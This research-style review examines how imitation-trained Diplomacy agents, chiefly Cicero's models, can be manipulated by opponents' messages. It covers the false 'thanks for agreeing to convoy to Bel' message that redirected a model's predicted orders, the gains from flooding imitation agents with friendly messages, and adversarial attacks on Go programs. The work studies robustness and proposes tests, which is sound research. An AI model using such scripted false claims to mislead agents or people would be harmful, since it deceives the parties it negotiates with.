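# Robustness of imitation-trained game agents to scripted persuasion and deception

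## Games with messages, and agents trained to imitate human players

An imitation-trained game agent learns from records of human games to predict what a human player would do next, a method also known as behavioral cloning. Where players talk to each other, the records include messages, and the model learns which actions tend to follow which messages. Some of these links are causal, as when a request for help brings help. Others are spurious, meaning that the message and the action occur together only because they share a cause. For example, people thank an ally for agreeing to a plan, and the agreement leads to both the thanks and the ally's move. An opponent who can type anything can thank the agent even when it has agreed to nothing. How much the opponent can gain this way is a question of robustness, which researchers have studied mostly in one board game.

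### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for a map of Europe, starting in 1901, as Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Of the map's 75 regions, 34 are supply centers, which count for the score and limit how many armies and fleets a player can keep. Each player starts with three or four supply centers, and a player who reaches 18 wins outright.

In the spring and fall of each game year, Diplomacy players negotiate in private, two at a time. Then they all submit orders, which take effect simultaneously. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. One unit attacking one defender fails, because equal strength means a standoff. The attack can succeed if a second unit supports it, and that unit may belong to another player. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*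 (2022) notes that, for this reason, players often need allies to make progress. The support must also match the move that the ally makes. German support for a French move into the Ruhr does not help a French army that goes to Munich.

No rule in Diplomacy enforces agreements between players. An ally who promised support can order an attack, and the victim finds out when the orders are revealed. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, a 2024 paper on advising players, describes a well-timed betrayal by a trusted ally as potentially catastrophic for the victim's chances. Players therefore need others to trust them, even though everyone has strong reasons to be suspicious.

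Most games end without an outright winner, and the players then divide the score. Under the sum-of-squares rule, a player who holds Cᵢ centers receives

Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²).

Suppose a game ends with the centers split 12, 10, 6, 4, 2, 0 and 0. The squares of these numbers add up to 300, so the leader scores 144/300, or 48%, and the player with two centers scores a little over 1%. The seven scores always sum to 100%, so their average is always 1/7, or about 14.3%. Nearly every Diplomacy experiment uses this average as its baseline, because an agent that averages more is taking more than an equal share.

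Much of the early research used the "no-press" variant, in which players communicate only through their moves. Cicero, an agent that combines a language model with a planning module, was the first to reach human level in the full game, where players talk freely. A team at Meta built it and entered it anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that it finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

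### Learning from people and learning from reward

Imitation training teaches a model to predict what human players do. Let x be everything a player could see at some moment (the board, past orders and the conversation so far), and let y be what the player then did, either a set of orders or the next message. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximize the sum of log p_θ(y | x) over all the recorded moments. Statisticians call this maximum-likelihood training because it makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the model.

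Training an agent to imitate human Diplomacy players takes a lot of games. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) introduced DipNet, an agent trained on more than 150,000 games. Cicero's developers had 125,261 games, and the 40,408 that included conversation contained nearly 13 million messages.

The training objective rewards only accurate prediction. If a certain kind of message helps predict a player's orders, the trained model will rely on it, even if such messages never changed anyone's orders. Ordinary human games do little to correct this mistake because the correlation mostly holds in them. Bakhtin and colleagues call pure behavioral cloning brittle for this reason.

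Imitators also tend to be weak players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that they underperform the people they copy in chess, Go and Diplomacy. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), imitators playing a game about dividing up items wrote fluent English but gave away too much.

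The main alternative is self-play reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays against copies of itself and training makes actions that led to higher scores more likely. It needs no human examples. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play algorithms converge on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average to any opponent. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go.

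So why bother with human data? Because the guarantee disappears once players have to cooperate. There may be many workable ways to coordinate, and an agent that has only met itself learns one of them. The clearest demonstration comes from Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, who trained an agent called DORA without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, averaging 87% over 26 games. The seven-player game went differently:

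| One agent | Against six copies of | Average score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, an agent built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | a second training run of DORA | 7.5% |
| second run of DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| agent trained by self-play from a human-trained start | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA was strong when the other players were mostly copies of itself, but below average among agents that play like people. It also failed to cooperate well with agents from another run of the same training procedure that differed only in its random seed. The authors attribute this to the support rule. Two allies must agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and although either arrangement works, a player who follows the wrong one is useless as a partner. The last row suggests that human data fixes much of this, since broadly the same learning method did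 far better among human-like agents when it started from networks trained on human games.

Language is the extreme case, because two programs that only talk to each other can use any code and have no reason to arrive at English. When Lewis and colleagues let both bargaining agents learn from reward, the dialogue drifted away from human language, so they kept one agent fixed as a model trained only to imitate human dialogue.

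Designers have mostly settled on training agents for reward while penalizing them for straying too far from what people do. Bakhtin and colleagues built Diplodocus, a no-press Diplomacy agent, this way. It played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, and its two versions had the highest average scores among everyone who played more than two games. Diplodocus could still surprise people. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert named Zijlstra recalls a game in which it moved early into one of Austria's home centers, which no-press players would often take as an act of war, and finished in an extremely strong position.

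Agents built on large language models depend somewhat less on recorded games, because the models have already learned English from other text. *Richelieu* (2024) describes a Diplomacy agent of this type that needed no collection of expert games. But a model can write fluent English without negotiating as people do. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found differences between the tactics of humans and language models, which they could reduce by further training. Developers who want an agent that people recognize as a normal partner therefore still have a reason to train it on human games, which risks teaching it spurious links.

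### Average performance and the worst case

Robustness is how well an agent does against the most damaging opponent it could feasibly face, whereas average performance is how well it does against the opponents it ordinarily meets. A feasible opponent has to obey the rules and can send only messages that any player could send, but it may have studied the agent for as long as it took to find a weakness.

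Good average performance does not guarantee robustness, even at a superhuman level. The attacking programs in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) could only place stones or pass, like any player, and lost to human amateurs, yet they beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied a version of KataGo that had trained on the known attack and no longer lost to it. After further training, the attacker won 92% of games against this version. Since nobody can check every opponent, Tseng and colleagues propose more practical standards. For instance, a robust agent should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and an attacker that beats it should take a lot of compute to train.

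With seven players the worst case needs more care, because no agent survives six others who have all decided to destroy it. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, therefore ask what a single opponent can achieve. They define the exploitability of a strategy π as

e(π) = (1/7) Σᵢ [ max vᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ) − vᵢ(π) ],

where vᵢ is player i's expected score, π₋ᵢ means that the other six keep playing π, and the maximum runs over every strategy π′ that player i might switch to. Put simply, seven copies of the agent sit down together, one of them makes way for an opponent who knows exactly how the other six play, and exploitability is the average improvement in that seat. Seven identical copies average 14.3%, so anything the newcomer scores above that is exploitation.

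Diplomacy is too large for anyone to compute the highest score an attacker could achieve, so each attack that researchers find gives only a lower bound. These bounds can differ greatly. Gray and colleagues tested a purely imitation-trained agent, the "blueprint" on which they built SearchBot. Two of the world's best Diplomacy players averaged 22.5% against six copies of it, which suggests a moderate weakness, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning scored at least 54%, about 40 points above an equal share. The same two experts averaged only 5.7% against SearchBot, which adds a short lookahead search to the blueprint. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because SearchBot was too slow to train an attacker against directly. An attacker trained against a fast imitation of SearchBot still scored at least 42%, but the imitation is probably much easier to exploit than SearchBot itself,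 so the true figure for SearchBot remains unknown. None of these games involved messages, which give an attacker another way to exploit an agent.

### Persuasion, lies and broken promises

An opponent can use messages against an agent in several ways that are easily confused. Persuasion is any attempt to use messages to change what another player does, and it can be entirely honest. For example, France may try to persuade Italy by truthfully pointing out that Austria has left Trieste undefended. A lie is a statement that the sender knows is false when sending it, including a promise the sender does not intend to keep. A promise is broken when a player does not do what they promised. The promise may have been a lie from the start, or the player may have meant it and then received a better offer.

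Cicero's developers wanted to label each message in their data with the moves it proposed. They could not read these off the final orders, because the sender might have been lying or might have changed plans afterwards. To deal with lies, they estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. To deal with changes of plan, they hid all later messages from the model that did the labeling.

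*Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of a conquest game with negotiation, likewise scores deception and follow-through separately. Human players followed through 65.4% of the time, and the language-model agents in the comparison did so 70.2% of the time. The moves show whether players followed through but not what they intended when they sent their messages, so the remaining third of the human cases can't all be counted as lies. The study gives no deception rate for its human players.

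Some experiments give players advance warning that messages may be unreliable. The instructions in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explain that messages are not binding and that the counterpart may not follow through. In game theory, "cheap talk" means messages that are free to send and don't bind the sender. An agent trained on human records gets such a warning only to the extent that people in those records lied and got caught in ways it can recognize.

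Scripted persuasion is a message or tactic that the attacker chooses in advance to move the agent toward some action. Scripted deception is a rule, also chosen in advance, for misleading the agent, such as always agreeing to a deal and then breaking it. Scripts are cruder than a human liar's tactics, but an experimenter can repeat them exactly.

### Ways of testing an agent

The simplest test is to keep a game position fixed, add or change one message, and measure how the agent's predicted moves shift. Researchers can also simulate hundreds of games in which one agent faces six copies of another, and compare its average score with 14.3%. A more aggressive approach is to freeze the agent and train an attacker against it by reinforcement learning, with the attacker's own score as the reward. To test deception specifically, researchers can write a program that makes agreements and breaks them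 according to a fixed rule. They can also have people play against the agent, then check the game records to see whether the players lied to it and what they gained by lying.

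## The false "thanks for agreeing" message in Diplomacy

The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the Cicero paper, reports a small experiment that shows an imitation-trained model acting on a spurious link between messages and orders. Cicero's developers had the model play England in one position from early in a game, then changed a single message. Before the change, the model put about 94% of its probability on orders that convoy an army to Norway, the natural continuation of England's opening. After the change, Russia's message to England read, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now put 85% on a convoy to Belgium.

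Norway and Belgium are both supply centers that nobody owns at the start of the game. Norway borders St Petersburg, one of Russia's home centers, so Russia would much rather the English army landed in Belgium. At least in the model's predictions, one sentence was enough to send the army there.

Before the message, Belgium had at most the remaining 6%, or odds of about 1 to 16. Afterwards the odds were almost 6 to 1 in favor. A shift this large would be correct only if players sent such thanks about 90 times as often before a convoy to Belgium as before any other move.

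The developers hypothesize that the model gets cause and effect wrong because human players send messages like Russia's almost only after a real agreement, and that it therefore treats such a message as a substitute for one. The developers also say that Cicero's planning eliminates this weakness.

Meta (2022) used a similar example when it announced Cicero. An opponent writes that they are glad the agent agreed to move its unit out of Paris, though it made no such agreement. Paris is a French home center, and leaving it empty can allow an attacker to capture it. According to Meta, an agent that relies purely on imitation might move the unit anyway, even if doing so is a clear blunder.

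The Paris example is more alarming than the Norway one, but it comes without measurements. Moving an army to Belgium is a reasonable choice for England. The main Cicero paper illustrates its dialogue model with three plans for England in one position, including a convoy to Belgium with French and German support. So the experiment shows that a message shifted the model from one sensible move to another. A blunder should be harder to induce, because people rarely make it and the model starts from a much lower probability. If a false thank-you also multiplied the odds of a blunder by 90, a move that began at 0.1% would reach only about 8%.

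### Observing a message and sending one

Some invented numbers show where the error comes from. Suppose that England agrees to take its army to Belgium in 5% of conversations. Russia thanks England after 20% of these agreements. Russia also sends the same thanks in 0.1% of the conversations without an agreement, perhaps because of a misunderstanding. In 100,000 conversations, this gives:

| | England agreed | England did not agree | Share of thanks with a real agreement |
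|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 5,000 | 95,000 | |
| Russia sends thanks as people normally do | 1,000 | 95 | 91% |
| Russia always sends thanks | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |

The second row is what the model sees in training. By Bayes' rule,

P(agreement | thanks) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

The third row is what happens when an opponent sends the message regardless. Sending it does not create an agreement, so the probability stays where it was:

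P(agreement | do(thanks)) = P(agreement) = 0.05.

The "do" is standard notation for an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. In human games, thanks are strong evidence that there was an agreement, but they are no evidence when the opponent would have sent them anyway.

The error carries over to the model's predictions of moves. Suppose that players make the convoy 90% of the time when they have agreed to it and 4% of the time when they haven't, and that the thanks don't change anyone's mind. After seeing thanks, a model that has learned the human pattern gives the convoy a probability of 0.91 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.04, or about 82%. If Russia always sends thanks, real players would make the convoy only 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.04, or about 8%, of the time. In practice, a few people might make the convoy because they take the thanks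 as a hint, so a small part of the link between thanks and convoys would be causal.

This depends on false thanks being rare. If Russia sent them in 1% of the conversations without an agreement, thanks would indicate a real agreement only 51% of the time, and at 5%, only 17%. A model trained on such games would have learned to give thanks less weight as evidence of an agreement.

Nobody seems to have counted how often human players send false thanks, but lies of any kind are uncommon. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed twelve human games in which the players had marked their own lies. Of 17,289 messages, 842 were lies, or just under 5%, and only 286 of those were about moves. False thanks are probably rarer still, because England knows what it agreed to. A human playing Russia has much more to gain by lying about Russia's own plans, which England can't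 check. An imitation-trained agent is therefore exposed to a lie that would be pointless against a person, because its training games contain hardly any examples of it.

### The conversation already shows that nobody agreed

The calculation above treats whether England agreed as unknown, but the model's input includes the conversation, which shows that England never agreed. The thanks should therefore leave the probability of the convoy at 4%.

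*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game with two boxes to explain why seeing the common cause matters. One box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model of the expert's play learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks at random but predicts the prize with certainty, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. The correct probability is one half. The problem disappears if the model can see where the prize is, because the choice of box then carries no extra information about the prize's location, and observing the choice leads to the same prediction as intervening on it.

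By the same logic, Russia's trick should have failed, because the model had the conversation and could in principle have checked whether England had agreed. The trick worked both because the model had learned to treat thanks as a sign of agreement and because it did not check the conversation.

Training does little to teach the model to check whether there was an agreement. With the numbers above, the shortcut "thanks means there was an agreement" is wrong in only 95 of 100,000 conversations. The shortcut is also much easier to learn, because the thanks are in one explicit sentence. An agreement can take many forms, such as "sure" in reply to a proposal from several messages earlier, and the model has to rule out all of them to establish that there was no agreement.

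The model's limited input may also have contributed. The developers cut it to 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, which had to hold the state of the game as well as the messages. In a long conversation, the agreement could fall outside this limit while the thanks remained inside it. The thanks would then be good evidence of an agreement the model could not see. The supplement reports no test of how much this contributed.

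The comparison with the boxes is only partial. Ortega and colleagues study models that mistake their own actions for evidence. Their solution treats those actions as interventions but still treats anything from outside as an ordinary observation. Russia's message comes from outside, so this solution would leave the weakness in place. The problem in Diplomacy is that the message now comes from a different kind of sender, who chooses it for its effect on the model.

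### How Cicero's developers used the link on purpose

The developers used the same link to prepare Cicero's training data. Cicero's dialogue model writes each message to express an intent, a set of planned moves for the speaker and the listener, so the developers needed to label each human message with the moves it proposed. Another model did the labeling by predicting the players' moves from their conversation up to that point.

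People often turn proposals down. After a message such as "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?", the best prediction may be that the army stays in Munich, which would be the wrong label for the message. So after the message they wanted to label, the developers inserted two invented ones, one from each player, both reading "I've entered those orders." The model then predicted what the players would do if they had just reached an agreement.

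In an example from the main paper, England asks whether France wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support Belgium. France says no, because its unit in Belgium is moving to Holland. To label England's question, the developers cut the conversation before France's answer and added the false agreement. The resulting label has the English fleet supporting Belgium and the French unit staying there, as England had proposed.

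The developers also hid the listener's conversations with everyone else from the model when it predicted the listener's moves. This made the model's input look as though the listener was coordinating only with the speaker.

They checked the labels against 194 messages that they had labeled by hand, and added three improvements one after another:

| Labeling model | Predictions that contained the right orders |
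|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
| Started from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue | 87% |
| With false agreement messages added | 93% |
| Trained only on turns that seemed truthful | 97% |

The false agreements account for 6 of the 20 percentage points, or about 12 of the 194 messages. This is a modest gain on a small test, and it might have been different if the developers had made the changes in another order. But it supports their explanation of the Norway example, because it shows that a made-up sign of agreement moves this kind of model's predictions toward whatever the players were discussing.

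The false message is harmless here because the developers wanted to know what the players would do if they agreed. An agent choosing its moves, however, has to decide what to do when nobody has agreed.

The last improvement came from dropping the 5% of turns most likely to provoke complaints about lying. The developers ranked the turns by a "lie score",

L = maxᵢ,ⱼ Σₘ Pᵢ→ⱼ(m | next turn's state, this turn's dialogue),

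where m runs over a list of such complaints. For each pair of players, a dialogue model estimates how likely player i is to begin the next turn by sending one of these complaints to player j. The score is the highest total for any pair. This method needs no examples that people have marked as lies, because players who feel deceived tend to say so.

Removing likely lies leaves fewer lies in the training games than in real Diplomacy, which should strengthen the model's tendency to take messages at face value. That is fine for labeling, where the goal is to work out what a message proposes, but it would be a bad idea for a model that has to choose moves against liars. The supplement describes the removal only for the labeling model.

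Cicero also used this link during play. Before it sent a message, a filter compared the predicted probability of Cicero's planned move with and without that message. If the message lowered the probability by more than 0.005, the filter blocked it as inconsistent with the plan. In a test on 1,013 messages, of which only 20 contradicted the plan, the filter caught 65% of the contradictions and blocked 24% of the other messages. The link doesn't have to be causal for this purpose, because a message that people seldom send before a certain move probably doesn't fit that move.

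Cicero uses a separate filter to predict how a message will influence its recipient, and causation matters here too. Cicero's developers acknowledge that it is difficult to distinguish language that causes an outcome from language that merely accompanies it, and they describe their method as a partial solution.

### The same mistake in driving and other tasks

The same problem occurs outside language. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to drive by imitating a person. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. This works well on the recordings, but on the road the light comes on only after the model has braked. A model trained without the dashboard in view has to brake in response to pedestrians instead, and drives better.

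de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the player's previous action to the input. The imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to play well, and some never managed it. Yet all the imitators were almost perfect at predicting the expert's actions in recordings they had not trained on. In Pong, the ones with the extra information were even slightly better at prediction, and still scored worse when they played.

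In earlier results from a realistic driving simulator, a model given the car's recent path predicted human driving better than one without it. But when the two models drove, the first covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Developers usually test an imitator on human games held out from its training data. Those games contain the same honest thanks as the training games, so a model with this weakness can easily pass the test and may even do better than a model without it. To find the weakness, someone has to send the agent a message that does not fit the circumstances.

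In the driving case, the correlation breaks because the imitator drives differently from the person it copied, but nobody is trying to make it crash. A Diplomacy opponent can search for the correlation they would gain most by breaking, so a correlation that would cause almost no trouble in ordinary games can matter a great deal.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then search for the subset that works best, either by asking an expert what to do in selected situations or by letting the network act and measuring its reward. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the case where the misleading input is the previous action, and its method needs only recordings. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai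 and colleagues vary a task's starting state to find out which inputs to hide from the imitator. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that the expert uses.

Some messages are excellent reasons to act, so hiding them from the agent makes much less sense than hiding a brake light, which never gives the driver a reason to brake. If France promises to support an attack, England may be right to launch it, and an agent that ignored every message would lose the benefit of having allies. The agent needs to distinguish between messages, often by comparing them with earlier ones. Asking experts looks more promising than hiding messages. Developers could insert false thanks into many positions, ask strong players what they would do, and add the answers to the training data.

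### Credulous listeners in game theory

Economists have studied a related question: how should you lie to someone who may believe you? Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, starts from the Allied invasion of France in 1944, when the Allies pretended that they would attack Calais and landed in Normandy. In a simplified version, the attacker announces a target and then both sides choose where to go:

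| Attacker's gain (and defender's loss) | Defend Normandy | Defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Calais | a | 0 |
| Attack Normandy | 0 | 1 |

The number a is greater than 1 because an undefended Calais is the better prize. If both sides are fully rational, the defender ignores the announcement and the attacker gains a/(1 + a) on average, which is about 0.58 when a = 1.4.

In the slides of a 2001 talk on the model, Crawford considers what happens when some defenders follow simple rules. Credulous defenders believe the attacker's announcement, while skeptical ones assume the opposite. An attacker who knows which type it faces can attack Calais and gain the full 1.4 either way, by announcing Normandy to a credulous defender or truthfully announcing Calais to a skeptical one. Training an agent to distrust every message would therefore not make it safe, because an opponent can exploit any fixed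 reaction.

The attacker usually doesn't know which kind of defender it faces, so its best announcement is the one that fools whichever simple type is more common, credulous or skeptical. Suppose half the defenders are credulous, a sixth are skeptical, and a third are sophisticated and guard Calais whatever the attacker announces. Announcing Normandy and attacking Calais succeeds only against the credulous half, for an average gain of 0.70. Announcing Calais and attacking Normandy also succeeds against the sophisticated third, for an average gain of 0.83. Crawford explains the Allies' choice of the less valuable target this way.

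An imitation-trained agent resembles a credulous defender, which is reasonable because believing messages is usually the right policy in games between mostly honest people. But the agent is easier to fool than the defenders in the model. An opponent who can practice against the same program does not have to guess its type and can try different messages until one works. People who get fooled also tend to become more careful, whereas a program with fixed parameters will keep making the same mistake.

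Believing Russia's message also requires a stranger kind of credulity than believing the attacker in Crawford's model, who lies about its own plans, which the defender cannot check. Russia lies about what England itself has said, and even a very gullible human player would probably remember not having said it.

### How much one position can show

The Norway experiment is a single example that the system's developers chose to illustrate a problem they believed the system had solved. It shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is, because the supplement does not report how many positions the developers tried or in what share of them a false thank-you would work.

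The example also leaves some doubt about which part of the message influenced the model. Russia claims an agreement, but also mentions Belgium, reveals what it wants and strikes a friendly tone. A simple request to convoy the army to Belgium might also have had a large effect. The developers report no such comparison. A more informative test would use many positions and compare false thanks with a plain request, and with false thanks sent just after England had explicitly refused. If false thanks still worked after a refusal, that would be strong evidence that the model does not check the claimed agreement against earlier messages.

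Such a test looks feasible. Meta invites researchers to download Cicero's code and models, though Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the repository as archived and last changed in April 2023. The experiment requires only the model, some positions and a few invented messages, not private human conversations. Nobody appears to have published a replication.

Counting how often people send false thanks would require the human messages. Meta did not release these publicly but offered them to researchers who applied. Wongkamjan and colleagues have already worked with them, so a count should be possible.

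The closest later experiment tested the complete Cicero agent instead of the imitation model. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, with three of the seven players able to send messages. In a third of the games, these players sent random messages from old human games, matched only by sender, recipient and year. Many of these messages would have referred to plans that did not exist, but the players did about as well with them as with Cicero's normal messages. The best form of communication, which let through only messages about moves, gained players 0.2 more supply centers than random messages did, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained them 2.8 centers. Random messages are a weak attack, however, since nobody chose them to make a particular player do a particular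 thing.

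## Friendly message volume in simulated Diplomacy games

Cicero's developers also tested imitation agents over whole games and found that an opponent could gain a lot just by writing to them more often. The *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describe simulations in which one agent played against six copies of another. Each matchup had 280 games, 40 with the single agent playing each of the seven countries, and every game stopped at the end of 1908. An equal share is again 14.3%.

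The six opponents were either Ciceros or "imitation agents", which copy highly rated players and do no planning.

Some of the single agents used a "talkative" setting. Normally, a model trained on human games decides whether and when the agent sends its next message. With the talkative setting, the agent sends any message it has planned for that turn after 15 seconds, which leads to about four times as many messages per game.

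| The single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% ± 1.7 | 14.3% |
| Cicero, talkative | 50.4% ± 1.9 | 15.7% ± 1.2 |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% ± 1.8 | 14.5% ± 1.1 |
| Cicero, talkative, without intents or filters | 52.0% ± 1.9 | |
| Cicero without nonsense filters | 35.8% ± 1.8 | |
| Cicero with position values learned only from human games | 25.8% ± 1.5 | 8.2% ± 0.8 |
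| Cicero, silent | 13.7% ± 1.2 | |
| Cicero, silent and ignoring messages | 10.8% ± 1.1 | 10.5% ± 1.0 |
| Diplodocus, which cannot use messages | 11.3% ± 1.0 | |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% ± 0.5 |
| Imitation agent, talkative | 23.6% ± 1.6 | 4.8% ± 0.5 |
| Imitation agent, silent | 1.1% ± 0.3 | |

The margins are probably standard errors, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance, but the effect of talking is far larger. Against six imitation agents, Cicero averaged 13.7% of the total score when silent, 32.0% at its normal volume and 50.4% when talkative, which left the six imitators about 8% each. A single imitation agent also gained from talking, although it plays no better than its six opponents. By comparison, Cicero lost only 6.2 points when the developers replaced its estimates of how good each position is, learned partly through self-play, with estimates learned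 from human games alone.

Against six Ciceros, the talkative setting added 1.4 points to Cicero's score and 0.3 to the imitation agent's, and chance could explain both.

The content of the messages seemed to matter much less than their number. The developers removed the intents that tied Cicero's messages to its planned moves, and switched off all the filters. Cicero then scored slightly higher against imitation agents than before, at both message volumes. When the developers plotted score against number of messages, the correlation was almost perfect and content had no visible effect.

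### Why more messages might help

The developers' explanation is that imitation agents have learned a spurious link between receiving many friendly messages from a player and treating that player well. In human games, an alliance leads to both. Time pressure probably strengthens the link, because a person who spends four of their five negotiating minutes writing to Italy must care about Italy. Many messages from a program don't show this, because it can hold all its conversations at once. In its league games, Cicero used a separate machine for each conversation.

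Unlike the weakness in the false "thanks for agreeing" example, this one can be exploited without any false messages, so an agent that checked every claim against the earlier conversation would still be vulnerable.

Studies of human games give the developers' explanation some support. Li and colleagues used a language model to label negotiation tactics in games from the same collection that Cicero's developers used. For each of the eight tactics, players who used it more tended to gain more supply centers that year. The correlation was 0.20 for building rapport and about 0.15 for both compliments and reassurance. Players who wrote more also used more of every tactic. However, these are correlations with the sender's own gains, and players' skill could explain both their use of tactics and their gains. The top 5% of players in Cicero's training data sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per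 turn as the average player.

In human games, friendliness is only a weak sign of coming betrayal. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, compared alliances that ended in betrayal with similar ones that lasted. Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting alliances, and the two sides sent less equal numbers of messages. But a classifier that used such signs identified coming betrayals with only 57% accuracy, against 52% by chance. Training on these games would therefore do little to make an imitator distrust a friendly player who writes a lot.

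Cicero gained about as much from going from normal to talkative (18.4 points) as from going from silent to normal (18.3 points), so the benefit of sending more messages can't come only from imitation agents punishing silence. Punishment for silence could still explain why a silent imitation agent averages only 1.1%. People do sometimes read silence as a threat. *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng, 2023) quotes a player who reasons, "He stopped talking to me, so I bet he's trying to turn England."

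Silence could still explain part of the second gain, because an agent that sends a normal number of messages overall may send none to some players. The model that schedules messages often set them too close to the end of the turn, or even after it, because its training data did not record when turns began and ended. The talkative setting corrects this, so it probably also reduces the number of players who receive no messages. It also makes messages arrive earlier, which gives recipients more time to respond, so the experiment changed timing as well as volume.

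More messages could also help legitimately, by letting allies coordinate their moves. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) studied language models playing a variant that rewards peaceful play. Cooperation was significantly worse without messages and tended to improve when players had more rounds to write them. Li and colleagues found that talk about moves correlated more strongly with gains (0.24) than any friendly tactic did.

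Removing intents did not lower Cicero's score, which suggests that coordination was not the main reason, since messages that no longer expressed its plans should then have been less useful. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because removing intents changes the messages only moderately. In a separate test described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, experts judged 93% of messages written with intents to be consistent with the agent's plan, and 83% of those written without them. Cicero also updates its plan after every message it sends or receives, and prefers moves that fit the conversation when several are about equally good, so it may carry out a proposal that was not part of its plan when it made it.

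The games against six Ciceros are better evidence against the coordination explanation. Ciceros also need allies, so if extra messages produced better joint plans, a talkative agent should have gained something in those games too. The margins allow for a gain of three or four points, but nothing close to 18.

Imitation agents may also be influenced by their own replies. In Cicero, each incoming message triggers a new decision about whether to write back. If the imitation agents use the same scheduling, they send more replies to a talkative opponent, and many of those replies are probably friendly. An agent that predicts its orders from the whole conversation then has its own friendly messages as input, and may predict the orders of a player who would help. The link between message volume and help would still be spurious, but it would depend on the recipient's messages as well as the sender's.

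### A test that could separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to control what the single agent sends, along with how much and when. The three main explanations predict different gains compared with saying nothing:

| Messages to each player, every turn | If friendly volume matters | If only silence matters | If coordination matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short greeting | Small gain | Large gain | No gain |
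| Many friendly messages without any plans | Large gain | Same as for one greeting | No gain |
| A few precise proposals, which the agent carries out | Small gain | Same as for one greeting | Large gain |

The second row is the most important control. If an agent could reach about 50% by sending only pleasantries, coordination could not be the reason. Repeating this control with the same number of neutral or rude messages would show whether friendliness matters. The developers write of "friendly messages", but they plotted the number of all messages. The two are hard to separate in human games because most of the talk is friendly. Jaidka and colleagues' annotators labeled only sentences that the senders had marked as truthful, and found friendliness in 65% of them.

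Researchers could test the effect of replies by hiding the imitation agents' own messages from the model that predicts their orders. They could also count how often the imitation agents support or attack the single agent, since the final score does not show what they did differently.

The experiment should not be hard to set up. The instructions for Cicero's code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, include a command for playing one Cicero against six imitation agents, so researchers would mainly have to replace Cicero's messages with scripted ones.

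### Imitation agents as test opponents

If a developer improved a negotiating agent's messages and tested it against imitation agents, the test would mostly measure whether the agent now sent more messages. This limits their use as test opponents, although they seem convenient because they write like people and can play hundreds of games.

The nonsense filters show how misleading the result can be. These 16 classifiers block messages with mistakes such as impossible moves. They caught 83% of the nonsense in labeled examples, and in league games they blocked about half of the dialogue model's messages. Against imitation agents, Cicero scored 32.0% with the filters and 35.8% without them. The difference could be chance, but a developer who relied on it would remove the filters. An agent trained by reward against such opponents would probably learn to flood them with messages.

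Imitation agents may still be useful for testing strategy if every version of an agent sends about the same number of messages. Cicero's developers left the talkative setting off in their basic comparison for this reason. With the setting on, Cicero averaged 25.8% against people in the league, half of what it scored against imitation agents. People may be better players, so their resistance to chatter need not account for the whole gap.

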